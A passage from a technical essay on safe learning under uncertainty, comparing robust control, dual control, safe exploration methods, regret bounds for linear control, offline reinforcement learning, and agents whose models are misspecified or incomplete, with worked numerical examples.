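Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing. When the agent acts, it follows a policy it learned earlier, which gives a reward of at most 1 but may do unlimited harm. Liaw and Plaut assume that acting is beneficial for one fully familiar input, and that the reward can fall only at a limited rate as inputs move away from it.

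Liaw and Plaut's agent draws a boundary around familiar inputs and always abstains outside it. Inside the boundary, it acts unless it has enough evidence that acting on similar inputs does harm. The boundary is wider when the agent has more steps ahead, because it has more time to make up for a limited loss. Liaw and Plaut proved that if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret relative to the best choice for every input approaches zero.

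They also proved that such an agent needs to be cautious. If extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that acts on its first input without checking how unfamiliar it is can have infinite expected regret. But caution isn't always enough. If every input is far from the familiar one, the agent has no safe place to start learning. Its only safe option is to abstain every time, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will vanish.

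## How an agent that knows its ignorance differs from a robust controller

A robust controller and a probing agent can start with the same model set. The robust controller plans for the whole set for as long as it runs, whereas the probing agent takes actions that may rule out some of those models. Some of these actions are dangerous, as defenders of robustness point out, including switching on the unfamiliar device to test it. But some agents can learn a great deal without leaving the safe set, the states within all safety limits. In some systems, an agent can't stay in the safe set unless it learns.

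### A system that needs a probe

Take a system with a single state *x* that follows the rule

next *x* = 1.2*x* + *bu* + *w*.

Without input or disturbance, *x* grows by 20% at every step. The controller chooses the input *u*. The strength of the input's effect, *b*, is constant, and the controller is given the range of *b*, 0.1 to 1.5, but not its value. The disturbance *w* can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step. The system starts at *x* = 0 and fails if *x* goes above 1 or below −1.

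A simple robust controller would use a fixed gain *k* and set *u* = −*kx*, so the next *x* would be (1.2 − *bk*)*x* + *w*. In the worst case, every disturbance pushes *x* further from 0, and its distance from 0 approaches 0.1/(1 − |1.2 − *bk*|). To keep this distance within the limit, *bk* must be between 0.3 and 2.1. If *b* is 0.1, *k* must be at least 3, but if *b* is 1.5, *k* must be at most 1.4, so no fixed gain is safe for both values of *b*.

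Doing nothing only postpones the problem. After *n* steps without input, the disturbances may have moved *x* as far as 0.5(1.2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1), which is 0.99 after six steps and 1.29 after seven.

Now suppose the controller begins with a probing input of 0.6. The state moves to 0.6*b* + *w*, which is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 even if *b* is 1.5, so this input is safe for every *b* in the range. After measuring the new *x*, the controller can calculate that *b* lies between (*x* − 0.1)/0.6 and (*x* + 0.1)/0.6, an interval at most 0.33 wide. A safe gain exists for any interval whose upper end is no more than seven times its lower end. The least favourable interval the probe can leave runs from 0.1 to 0.43, and any gain from 3 to 4.8 is safe for all of it. Such a gain also keeps *x* within the limit from any state the probe can produce.

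For example, let *b* be 0.4 and the first disturbance 0.05. The probe moves *x* to 0.29, which implies that *b* is between 0.32 and 0.65. The controller chooses a gain of 2.48, which leaves at most 42% of *x* at each step, plus the disturbance, for every *b* in that interval. The next input is −0.72. If the second disturbance is −0.03, the new observation narrows the interval to between 0.32 and 0.58. After that, *x* stays close to 0, so the inputs are small and provide little further information about *b*, but the controller can keep *x* small without it.

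If the first input, which serves as the probe, is below about 0.33, it may leave an interval too wide for any single gain. An input above 0.6 could break the limit. A controller designed only to gain information would use an input of 1 rather than 0.6, because the larger input would narrow *b* to within 0.2. But if every *b* in the range is equally likely and the disturbance is as likely to push up as down, an input of 1 breaks the limit about 36% of the time.

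The controller can delay the probe, but not for long. Once *x* is above about 0.86, no input is safe for every *b*, because an input strong enough to hold the state when *b* is 0.1 would drive it past −1 when *b* is 1.5. A controller that has done nothing for five steps can still probe safely, but after six it may have no safe input left. The controller must therefore learn about *b* in time to stay safe, and the worst-case check keeps the probe itself safe.

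A robust control theorist could fairly claim this as a success for robustness. "Apply 0.6, then choose a gain that suits the remaining interval" is a single policy that works for every *b*, and worst-case reasoning produced it. Rantzer's minimax version of dual control also uses worst-case reasoning to derive a policy that learns. The example therefore shows the advantage of using observations to shrink the model set over treating the whole set as possible at every step, rather than an advantage of learning over worst-case reasoning.

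The probe is less important if the designer knows that *b* is at least 0.3, because the controller can then stay safe without learning. A fixed gain of 1.33 keeps *x* within 0.5 of 0 for the whole range of *b*. Learning would improve only performance. After a probe of 0.6, the controller could choose a gain that eventually keeps *x* within about 0.18 of 0, but the probe itself may push *x* as far as 1.

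### What stays fixed and what changes

Three kinds of controller are easy to confuse because two of them learn and two offer a guarantee for every model in a set. The scalar system shows how the three differ.

| | Robust controller | Bayesian dual controller | Learner with a worst-case check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The model set and the controller | The prior and the cost to minimise | The initial model set, the noise bound and the safety limit |
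| What it updates | Nothing except the state it reacts to | Its beliefs | The models that remain possible, and its plan for them |
| When its guarantee holds | From the first action, for every model in the set | On average over the prior | From the first action, for every model in the set |
| What it must assume | The truth is in the set, and one controller suits the whole set | The prior gives the truth reasonable weight | The truth is in the set and doesn't change, the noise bound is right, and some early action is both safe and informative |

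H-infinity control belongs in the first column. The controller in the third column gives a guarantee as strong as the robust controller's without needing a single gain that works for every possible value of *b*, but it relies on more assumptions. If *b* drifted after the probe, or one disturbance exceeded 0.1, the controller could rule out the true value of *b* and choose an unsafe gain.

A Bayesian dual controller can also respect safety limits if its designer penalizes failure heavily enough. It will then avoid inputs that are likely to cause failure under its prior, but it will still accept a small risk of failure whenever the expected benefit is large enough. The controllers in the other two columns are designed never to accept such a risk.

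### Exploring outward from a safe set

In the scalar system, the controller knows where the limit is but not how strongly its inputs affect the system. A robot in an unfamiliar building often has the opposite problem, because it knows how its wheels respond but not where the stairs are.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method for a simpler version of this problem. The agent chooses settings for a system, some of which are unsafe. It starts with a few that it knows are safe and measures the safety margin at those settings. If the margin can't change too quickly, a large enough margin at one setting proves that its neighbours are safe too, so the agent can try them next. For instance, if the margin at some point is at least 0.5 and can fall by at most 2 per metre, everything within 25 centimetres is safe.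 The known safe set grows until the margins at its edge are too small to extend it.

A robot can't jump between measuring points the way a dial setting can jump between values, so *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) requires a safe path to each point and a safe path back. The robot knows its own dynamics but not the function *q*(*x*), which gives the safety margin at state *x*. It must keep *q*(*x*) at 0 or above at all times.

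The robot models *q* with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which a measurement at one point also narrows the bounds at nearby points. After *n* measurements it has a lower bound *l*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*) and an upper bound *u*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*) on the margin at every state. It travels only through states where the lower bound is at least 0. Among the states it can reach and return from, it looks for one where

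*u*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*) − *l*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*) ≥ ε,

where ε is the accuracy the designer wants. It measures the margin there, updates both bounds and goes back to a part of the space where it can remain safely. It stops when no such state is left.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that the robot stops after a limited number of measurements. The limit is the largest *n* for which

*n* / (β<sub>*n*</sub>γ<sub>*n*</sub>) ≤ *C*/ε², where *C* = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²).

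Here σ measures the noise, γ<sub>*n*</sub> is the most information that *n* measurements could provide about *q*, and β<sub>*n*</sub> sets how wide the bounds must be to hold with the required probability. The proof relies on every permitted measurement resolving at least a certain amount of uncertainty. For the usual kinds of smooth function, the information available grows more slowly than the number of measurements, so the robot must eventually run out of places where a measurement would resolve that much.

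The limit can be large. It is about 10,800 measurements when the noise and the accuracy ε are both 0.1, the bounds have a 5% chance of failing, the constant that bounds how irregular *q* can be is 1, and γ<sub>*n*</sub> is 10. Halving ε would quadruple the limit if γ<sub>*n*</sub> and β<sub>*n*</sub> stayed the same.

They also prove that the robot doesn't stop too early. Suppose it has stopped, but some reachable place it hasn't certified might still be safe by a margin of at least ε. The path to that place must leave the certified region at some point, where the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is still at least ε. The gap between the bounds there is at least ε, so the robot would have gone there to measure instead of stopping.

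With high probability, the robot never breaks the limit and eventually certifies everything that any method could certify to the same accuracy, so safe exploration need not be timid. The requirement to return also keeps the robot out of states it could not leave.

The assumptions exclude some important cases, however. Somebody must supply the first safe region and a bound on how irregular *q* is. The robot can't cross dangerous ground to reach a safe area on the far side. Prajapat and colleagues' theorem also excludes systems that can't approach the unknown carefully. Their example is a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction, towards an obstacle at an unknown angle. The pendulum has to come close to the obstacle to locate it, and by then it can't turn back.

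Exploring everything may also waste time when the robot has a particular job to do. In a second version of the method, the robot compares the best place it has certified as safe with the best place it hasn't yet ruled out. While the uncertified place looks better, the robot takes measurements that help settle whether it can go there. Once the certified place is at least as good, the robot goes there and stops exploring. This brings the method closer to dual control, where an agent learns only what could change its decision.

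### Experiments with drones and racing cars

These theorems establish when an agent can learn safely, but not how much it gains by learning. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) compare several controllers in simulation, including their own planner, Dual-gatekeeper, which builds on their earlier quadrotor planner. Dual-gatekeeper checks possible detours for safety and cost. From those that pass, it picks the one expected to reduce uncertainty about the unknown parameters most, with a preference for quick results.

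In the quadrotor test, the aircraft had to fly past obstacles to a goal, and its drag coefficient could be anywhere from 0 to 1. One controller kept the full range throughout, as a robust controller would. A second learned passively, updating the range with data from its normal flight. A third added a reward for information to its ordinary objective, and the fourth was Dual-gatekeeper. The table gives the cost of each mission as a percentage of the cost without learning.

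| Layout of obstacles | No learning | Passive learning | Reward for information | Dual-gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 70.9 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| Second | 100 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 77.7 |
| Third | 100 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 77.2 |

Learning reduced Dual-gatekeeper's mission costs by 22% to 36%, but passive learning accounted for about four fifths of that reduction in the first layout and at least 95% in the others. Normal flight already narrowed the range of possible drag by more than 98%. This resembles the accidental learning that weakened the case for probing in Bar-Shalom and Tse's simulations. The controller with a reward for information narrowed the range slightly more than Dual-gatekeeper did in every layout, but its mission costs were higher than with passive learning.

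The racing test gave a more extreme result. The friction between tyres and road was between 0.45 and 1.05. A car whose controller always allowed for this whole range took 244.9 seconds to complete a lap. With passive learning the lap took 77.1 seconds, and with Dual-gatekeeper it took 76.4. Deliberate exploration therefore saved less than a second beyond the 168 seconds that passive learning saved. However, Dual-gatekeeper spent only 10.5 seconds on informative manoeuvres, while controllers with a reward for information spent between 71 and 76.5.

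These figures measure performance, and Naveed and colleagues do not report how often each of the four controllers broke a safety limit. For the quadrotor, they rely on a theorem that guarantees safety for every drag coefficient in the range and every allowed disturbance, as long as a safe backup path is available each time the controller replans.

The guarantee for the racing car is weaker. Before accepting a manoeuvre, the planner simulates it 1,000 times with friction and disturbances drawn at random from their possible ranges. It then calculates a statistical upper limit on the chance of failure and compares this with a tolerance set by the designer. Naveed and colleagues tested three tolerances on a road whose true friction was 0.45, the lowest value in the range:

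| Tolerance | Failures in 1,000 simulations of the chosen manoeuvre | Upper limit on chance of failure | Result over eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.7% | No violation |
| 5% | 22 | 4.1% | Tyre forces broke their limit |
| 10% | 66 | 9.4% | Tyre forces broke their limit |

The guarantee allows some failures, so two violations in three short runs don't contradict it. But the simulations average over all the friction values that remain possible, so a manoeuvre that fails only on the most slippery roads can pass and still be very dangerous on one of them. A worst-case check would have tested the slippery road separately. The lap times above come from the 5% setting, so they don't show how fast the car would be under the strictest tolerance.

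The guarantee also covers each replanning separately, not the whole lap, so small risks can add up, as they do for an agent that uses many unfamiliar devices without testing them.

What appears to be an earlier version of the paper does include a count of safe runs. Naveed and colleagues tested each method in ten runs of up to ten laps and called a run safe only if the car finished all ten laps without a violation. The true friction was 0.90, and each run began with a random friction estimate between 0.2 and 2.0.

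| Method | Safe runs | Average lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate, no safety check | 3 of 10 | 5.0 |
| Reward for information, no safety check | 2 of 10 | 7.9 |
| Slow fallback policy only | 10 of 10 | 17.0 |
| Trust the estimate, with safety check | 10 of 10 | 15.7 |
| Reward for information, with safety check | 8 of 10 | 21.6 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 10 of 10 | 8.1 |

The car that relied on its estimate without a safety check finished safely only when the estimate was 0.81, 0.90 or 1.12, all fairly close to the true value. Adding a reward for information didn't make it safer. Most of the safety improvement came from the safety check, and learning with the check in place roughly halved the lap time. These results are the experiments' clearest evidence for combining the two approaches.

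Ten trials are very few, though. A method that fails in 25% of runs would still complete ten in a row safely about 6% of the time. Two of the ten cars rewarded for gathering information also failed despite the safety check, which again relied on random simulations.

A safety check can also prevent an agent from learning. In their first quadrotor study, Naveed and colleagues flew an aircraft with two unknown drag coefficients through a narrow corridor. The check rejected many of the informative detours because they came too close to the walls. The planner narrowed the range of one coefficient by 89% but the other by only 34%. The mission's cost was still 19% lower than with a robust plan that never learned, but the study had no passive learner for comparison, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to exploration.

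### Learning about other drivers

Drag and friction stay the same whatever the controller's goal, but other people respond to what a robot does. A driver who wants to change lanes may edge towards the gap to see whether the driver behind makes room. The result of this probe depends on that driver's willingness to cooperate.

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) applies dual control to such encounters. The robot infers the other agent's hidden goals, attention and willingness to cooperate from that agent's behavior. It also has a shield, a supervisory system that replaces the robot's plan with a safe fallback when danger is imminent.

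A shield separates safety from learning even more sharply than Dual-gatekeeper does. The planner can be wrong about the other driver, because the shield should step in before a mistake causes a crash. But sudden braking or swerving is inefficient, so a good planner avoids triggering the shield when it can. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) describes a planner that takes possible future interventions into account. It performed better than a planner that inferred people's intentions in the same way but ignored the shield, in simulated drives with recorded human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

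That comparison is mainly about how to drive efficiently when a shield is available. The shield's safety depends on its model of what other people might do. If the model includes everything a driver could physically do, the robot may hardly be able to move in traffic. If it includes only the reasonable things drivers usually do, the shield no longer protects against drivers who do something else. The robot can learn that a particular driver is paying attention, which helps with this choice, but a driver who has given way once may not do so again.

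### What robustness costs in a linear system

For linear systems, theorists can compare a robust learner with a less cautious one mathematically. The standard problem has the form

next *x* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *w*,

where *x* and *u* are lists of numbers, *A* and *B* are unknown tables of coefficients and *w* is bell-shaped noise. As in LQG control, the cost grows with the square of the errors and of the control effort, but here the controller sees the whole state. Its regret after *T* steps is its total cost minus the cost of the best controller for someone who knew *A* and *B* from the start.

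*Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2018) analyses a controller that learns in stages. At each stage it estimates *A* and *B*, calculates how wrong the estimates might be and designs a control law that is robust to errors of that size. It also adds random noise to its inputs so that it keeps learning. The paper proves that the controller's regret grows no faster than about *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

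*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) showed that a controller can do better by ignoring the margin of error and treating its estimated model as correct, an approach called certainty equivalence. This controller adds random noise in the same way as the robust one, but its regret grows roughly as √*T* rather than *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Over a million steps, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*<sup>2/3</sup> is 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

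A rough calculation explains the two rates. Let *s* be the typical size of the added noise. Over *T* steps, the noise adds about *s*²*T* to the total cost, and the error in the estimates falls to about 1/(*s*√*T*). Dean and colleagues could guarantee only that the robust controller's extra cost per step is proportional to this error, which adds up to about √*T*/*s* over *T* steps. The sum of *s*²*T* and √*T*/*s* is smallest when *s* is about *T*<sup>−1/6</sup>, which makes both terms about *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

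Mania and colleagues proved that for the certainty-equivalent controller, the extra cost per step is proportional to the square of the error, because the cost is nearly flat around the best controller. An error of 1% adds roughly 0.01% to the cost. Over *T* steps the extra cost totals 1/*s*², and choosing *s* to best balance this against *s*²*T* gives a regret of about √*T*.

In *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020), Simchowitz and Foster proved that the lowest achievable regret in general grows roughly as √(*d*<sub>*u*</sub>²*d*<sub>*x*</sub>*T*), where *d*<sub>*x*</sub> and *d*<sub>*u*</sub> are the dimensions of the state and input and *T* is the number of time steps. Certainty equivalence with simple random noise achieves this rate, so more sophisticated exploration can improve only the constants.

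These results favour learning over robustness only once the estimates are fairly accurate, because the squared-error rule doesn't hold before then. In that earlier stage, which is the most dangerous, a certainty-equivalent controller may be unstable. In the scalar system, a controller that took the midpoint of the range, 0.8, as its estimate of *b* would choose a gain of 1.5 to cancel the growth in *x*. If *b* were really 0.1 or 1.5, the distance from 0 would then grow by 5% at each step. A controller designed for the whole margin of error would prevent this growth, although there may be no such controller for a range that wide. The proofs avoid the problem of early instability by assuming that the designer can supply an initial controller that already keeps the system stable.

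Regret is also a measure of performance, not safety. A single excursion to 100 adds as much to a squared cost as 10,000 excursions to 1, although only the first may wreck the machine. None of these controllers can guarantee that the system stays within a fixed limit, because Gaussian noise has no maximum. The difference between *T*<sup>2/3</sup> and √*T* is therefore of little help in choosing a controller when the main concern is such a limit.

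### Learning from data that someone else collected

An agent can also avoid dangerous exploration by learning from a fixed set of past data before it acts, which is called offline reinforcement learning. Some uncertainty remains because the data don't cover every situation. For years, the usual remedy was pessimism, which means giving a low value to actions that the data cover poorly, or avoiding them.

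Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues challenged this in *Offline RL Policies Should Be Trained to Be Adaptive* (2022). They argued that an agent with limited data doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in, but will get evidence about this once it starts to act. The best policy therefore depends on what has happened since the agent began, not only on its current state. Such a policy is called Bayes-adaptive because it accounts for how the agent's beliefs will change.

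An agent has to leave a building. One of four doors is unlocked, with probabilities estimated from data at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Trying a door takes a minute. A staircase certainly leads out but takes ten minutes. If the agent can only pick one door and keep trying it, it might stay inside forever whichever door it picks, so a pessimistic agent takes the stairs. An agent that can remember which doors it has tried gets out in two minutes on average and four in the worst case, which is still faster than the stairs.

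The pessimistic agent in this example goes wrong by considering only policies that can't respond to what it observes, not by considering the worst case. The fixed gain in the scalar system has the same weakness. The remedy in both cases is to let the policy depend on past observations, then judge the policy as a whole.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism* (2025) tests the idea on larger problems with an agent called Neubay. Neubay learns a collection of plausible world-models from the data, then trains a policy with memory to earn the highest average reward across them, with no penalty for unfamiliar actions. On D4RL and NeoRL, two standard collections of offline learning tasks, it generally matched or beat the leading pessimistic methods. The Bayesian approach should have the greatest advantage where the data are poor, because a pessimistic agent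 stays close to the behaviour in the data even if that behaviour is bad.

These benchmarks measure the reward an agent collects, mostly in simulated tasks where a failed attempt ends and the next one starts afresh. Their results are therefore evidence that pessimism can waste opportunities, but not that an adaptive agent is safe. Suppose that one of the wrong doors in the example opens onto a long drop. Once an adaptive agent chooses that door, its memory is of no use. If the data don't reveal which door it is, an agent following the worst-case rule will again take the stairs, but one that maximises expected reward will take them only if its prior assigns a high enough probability to the drop.

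## When the truth is outside the agent's models

An agent that suspects a long drop behind one of the doors can compare the drop with the stairs. If its prior gives the drop too little probability, the designer can raise that probability. The designer can't do this for a danger missing from the agent's model set, because the prior doesn't cover it.

Suppose some of the unfamiliar devices are of a third kind, which pass the test but still do harm. An agent that tests one and then uses it ends up with −101. The agent's models don't include such devices, so it still values testing first at 8.5. If the third kind makes up a share *h* of all devices, and the rest are benign or detectably harmful in the same proportions as before, the true value of testing first is 8.5(1 − *h*) − 101*h*.

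| Share of third kind | Use untested | Test first | Ask a mentor who recognises the third kind | Ask a mentor who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3% | 1.4 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| 10% | −6.0 | −2.5 | 6.6 | −3.5 |

Testing first is better than leaving the device alone if the third kind makes up less than about 7.8% of cases. But even if it makes up only 3%, an agent that tests twenty devices and uses the ones that pass has about a 46% chance of doing harm at least once, though it believes that chance is zero.

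When a device passes the test and then does harm, the agent can't update properly, because its model gave that outcome a probability of zero and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The designer could fix this with a small change to the model, allowing the test to be wrong at some unknown rate. The agent could then count how often passed devices do harm, and would stop using them if the count was high. It would attribute the harm to a faulty test and never discover the third kind, but it would act well. So a false model can be good enough if it is right about the facts the decision depends on, but the designer has to guess in advance which facts those are.

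There are general reasons to expect the truth to lie outside the agent's set of models. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, add a problem that arises when agents model each other. Suppose two players each assume the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and then at least one player faces an opponent whose strategy isn't among that player's models.

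### One wrong bound

A wrong assumption can also lead an agent to draw false conclusions from good data. Consider again the system that follows the rule next *x* = 1.2*x* + *bu* + *w* and fails if *x* leaves the range from −1 to 1. The controller assumes that the disturbance *w* never exceeds 0.1. Suppose *b* is actually 0.1 and the first disturbance is 0.3.

The controller starts at 0 and probes with an input of 0.6, which moves *x* to 0.06 + 0.3 = 0.36. By the same calculation as before, it infers that *b* lies between about 0.43 and 0.77, a range that now excludes the true value of 0.1. It picks a gain of 2, which would cut *x* to at most a third of its size at each step for any *b* in that range. With the true *b*, however, the multiplier is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so the controller no longer brings *x* back toward 0, and every later disturbance adds to *x* permanently. Seven disturbances of 0.1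 in the same direction would push *x* past its limit. If the disturbances are instead drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, *x* will still eventually pass the limit, after a few hundred steps on average.

The probe was safe and the arithmetic was correct. One false bound turned an informative experiment into a confident mistake.

### Where beliefs settle

More data may not correct such mistakes. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when none of a Bayesian's models is true, her beliefs end up, under certain conditions, confined to a particular set of models, but may keep shifting within it. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, describe this set as the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, the measure that Inq used for information gain. Kleijn and van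 der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for much larger model sets, so adding models doesn't remove the problem if the truth still isn't among them.

Suppose an agent considers only two possible rates of harm among devices that pass the test, 2% and 30%, and the true rate is 10%. The divergence is 0.084 for the first model and 0.116 for the second, so the evidence favours the first. If the agent starts with even odds and sees 10 harmful devices in 100, its odds become about 25 to 1 in favour of the 2% model. After 50 in 500, they are about nine million to one. On the 2% model, using a passed device is worth 10 − 110 × 0.02 = 7.8, but at the true rate it is worth −1. More data therefore make the agent more confident in the wrong choice. The agent would choose correctly if it used the 30% model, but that model predicts the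 data less well.

Beliefs may also fail to settle. Suppose an agent watches repeated tosses of a fair coin and thinks the chance of heads is either 25% or 75%. Both models are equally far from the truth. Starting from even odds, the odds in favour of the 75% model are 3 to the power of heads minus tails, so an excess of ten heads makes the agent favour that model by 59,049 to 1. In a long enough series, tails will lead by ten and the agent will become just as sure of the 25% model, and these reversals will continue forever.

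### When an appetite for information makes things worse

In these examples, the agent's actions don't affect the data it receives. An agent that experiments does influence its data, and Fudenberg and colleagues studied what happens when such an agent has a false model. In their example, a seller can charge a low, middle or high price. She thinks that customers respond either weakly to price, which would make the high price best, or strongly, which would make the low price best, but both models are wrong.

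| Price | Profit if customers respond weakly | Profit if they respond strongly | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

When the seller charges the high price, she earns −1.3 on average, which is closer to −3 than to 1. She takes this as evidence that customers respond strongly, and eventually lowers the price. At the low price she again earns −1.3, which now favours the other model. The middle price is uninformative because both models predict the same profit there.

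A seller who cares only about immediate profit charges the middle price whenever she gives neither model more than a 75% probability. At that price she learns nothing more, so she stays there. A patient seller expects to gain a lot from finding out which model is right, so she never charges the middle price. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the seller's prices and beliefs settle if her discount rate is above 6/σ², where σ measures the noise in profits, and almost surely never settle if it is below. By the true figures in the table, the patient seller earns −1.3 per period on average, and the impatient one ends up earning −0.3.

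If the truth is in the model set, a sufficiently patient agent will probably learn enough to act well, while an impatient one may stop too early. Here patience does harm, because the patient seller keeps paying for information indefinitely when her models keep predicting a benefit that doesn't exist. The example is deliberately extreme, and patience won't always do damage. But an agent calculates the value of information from its models, so a false model can make that value too high or too low.

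Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) show in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that if such an agent settles on one action, that action must be the best one according to the models that best fit the data the action produces. The agent can therefore get stuck with a bad action and see nothing in its own experience to favour another.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Engineers ran into a related problem with adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains as they run. By about 1980, control theorists had proved that several of these designs were stable, provided that the real system had no more internal dynamics than the model. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein tested what happens without that assumption in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). Their best-known system is

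2/(*s* + 1) × 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229),

where *s* stands for taking a rate of change. The designer's model contains only the first factor. The second describes a much faster response that hardly alters slow signals, so slow tests wouldn't reveal it.

Suppose the controller feeds the output back with gain *k*. According to the model, the system is stable for every positive *k*. The true system is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458*k*, so it becomes unstable when *k* passes about 17. An adaptive controller that relies on the model can raise the gain past this point, because the model sets no upper limit on *k*.

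In one simulation, the command was constant and a small, steady oscillation disturbed the output. The adaptation rule changed the gain in proportion to the error multiplied by the output. The oscillation affected both, so their product was positive on average and the gain rose slowly until the system became unstable. Rohrs and his colleagues concluded that engineers could not rely on the existing algorithms in practice. Åström, who analysed an early version of the counterexample in 1983, attributed much of the problem to commands that contained too little information to determine the controller's parameters.

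Control theorists responded with several repairs. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough for ordinary disturbances to explain it. Leakage steadily pulls the gains back towards a value chosen in advance. Projection keeps them within fixed limits, so a limit of 10 would have prevented the instability above. These methods work, but they all require information that the original designs didn't. For example, the dead zone requires a bound on the disturbances, and knowing that 10 is a safe limit and 20 is not requires some idea of the fast response. The repairs add some of the missing possibilities to the model set, but they don't protect against those that are still missing.

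### The same blind spot in robust control

A robust agent has no advantage against a danger outside its set of models. The worst-case agent that leaves every unfamiliar device alone happens to be safe from the third kind, because that kind does harm only when somebody uses it. But if a device explodes unless somebody switches it off within an hour, and the agent has never thought of such a device, it still scores leaving the device alone at 0 and walks away. The pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor also relies on its set containing the truth.

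The fixed gain of 1.33 in the scalar system has the same weakness. If *b* is really 0.1, below the range of 0.3 to 1.5 that the gain suits, each step multiplies *x* by 1.2 − 0.133, or about 1.07, so *x* keeps growing and the system fails.

However, robust controllers often cope better with a small error in their assumptions. With a gain of 1.33 and any *b* in that range, a single disturbance of 0.3, three times the assumed maximum, could push *x* past its usual limit of 0.5 but no further than 0.7, and the controller would then bring it back. The same disturbance permanently misled the probing controller because it had used the bound to rule out models. An agent that draws stronger conclusions from its assumptions can be harmed more when one of them is false. Some margin is therefore worth keeping even after learning, though no margin covers an entirely different kind of possibility.

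### Noticing that no model fits

An agent that knows its list of models may be incomplete can check whether any of them fits its observations. With this check, the probing controller would find its mistake at the next step. With *x* at 0.36 and a gain of 2, it predicts that *x* will move to somewhere between −0.22 and 0.22, but *x* will actually be between 0.26 and 0.46, as long as the second disturbance is no larger than 0.1. No value of *b* agrees with both observations, so one of the controller's assumptions must be wrong.

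It then has to decide which one. Suppose it suspects the noise bound, raises it to 0.3, and starts again with both observations. If the second disturbance was zero, the possible values of *b* now run from 0.1 to 0.52. If the controller treats the large disturbance as a rare event and plans for disturbances of 0.1 from then on, any gain from 3 to 4 is safe for the whole range. If it plans for disturbances of 0.3 at every step, no single gain is safe for the whole range. So admitting more possibilities may leave the agent with no acceptable plan until it learns more.

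With random data, a contradiction is rarely so clear, and Bayes' rule can't show that all the models fit badly because it only compares them with each other. The agent that saw 10 harmful devices in 100 is about 96% sure of the 2% model. But if that model were true, 10 or more harmful devices would turn up in only about one in 29,000 samples of that size. The 30% model fits even worse, since it would produce 10 or fewer in only about one in 640,000. An agent that ran both checks would realise that it needs a third model. The patient seller could do the same, because her average profit at the high price would approach −1.3, which neither of her models allows.

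These checks come too late if the first bad surprise is fatal. The agent with the devices learns that its model is wrong only when a device it has passed does harm. Discovering that its model fits badly also doesn't give the agent a better one, although it is a good reason to stop and call a mentor.

### Acting on an incomplete list

In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2013) consider what an agent should do before any such evidence arrives. The agent can't list the possibilities it is unaware of, but it can infer from past surprises that such possibilities probably exist. They defend the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb for this situation. The agent first sets aside the options that are open to unfavourable surprises, then chooses among the others by expected utility.

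An agent that followed this rule would refuse to use the unfamiliar device even after a successful test, and would instead leave it alone or ask the mentor. The agent would only need to recognise that unfamiliar devices have caused surprises before, without having to imagine the third kind of device. In the scoring rule from *Unintended Consequences*, this would correspond to giving unforeseeable outcomes a very low value.

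To apply the rule, the agent must judge which options are open to surprises, and its limited awareness affects that judgement too. Doing nothing can be dangerous, as with the device that explodes unless somebody switches it off, but people tend to assume that it is familiar and safe. An agent that applied the rule strictly might also find that every option is open to some surprise. Precaution seems most useful when the agent has at least one option with a long, uneventful record.

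An incomplete list may also leave out good options. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study a Markov decision process in which the agent doesn't know all the actions it could take. It has a special "explore" action that sometimes reveals a new one. Let *D*(*t*) be the probability that the *t*-th attempt succeeds when one action remains undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. Unless success is certain at some attempt, the agent can learn to act nearly optimally exactly when

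*D*(1) + *D*(2) + *D*(3) + … = ∞.

The chance of failing *N* times in a row is the product of the terms 1 − *D*(*t*). If *D*(*t*) is 1/(*t* + 1), the product is 1/(*N* + 1), so the agent almost certainly finds the action if it keeps trying. If *D*(*t*) is 1/(*t* + 1)², the product never falls below one half, so the agent has at least an even chance of missing the action however long it searches.

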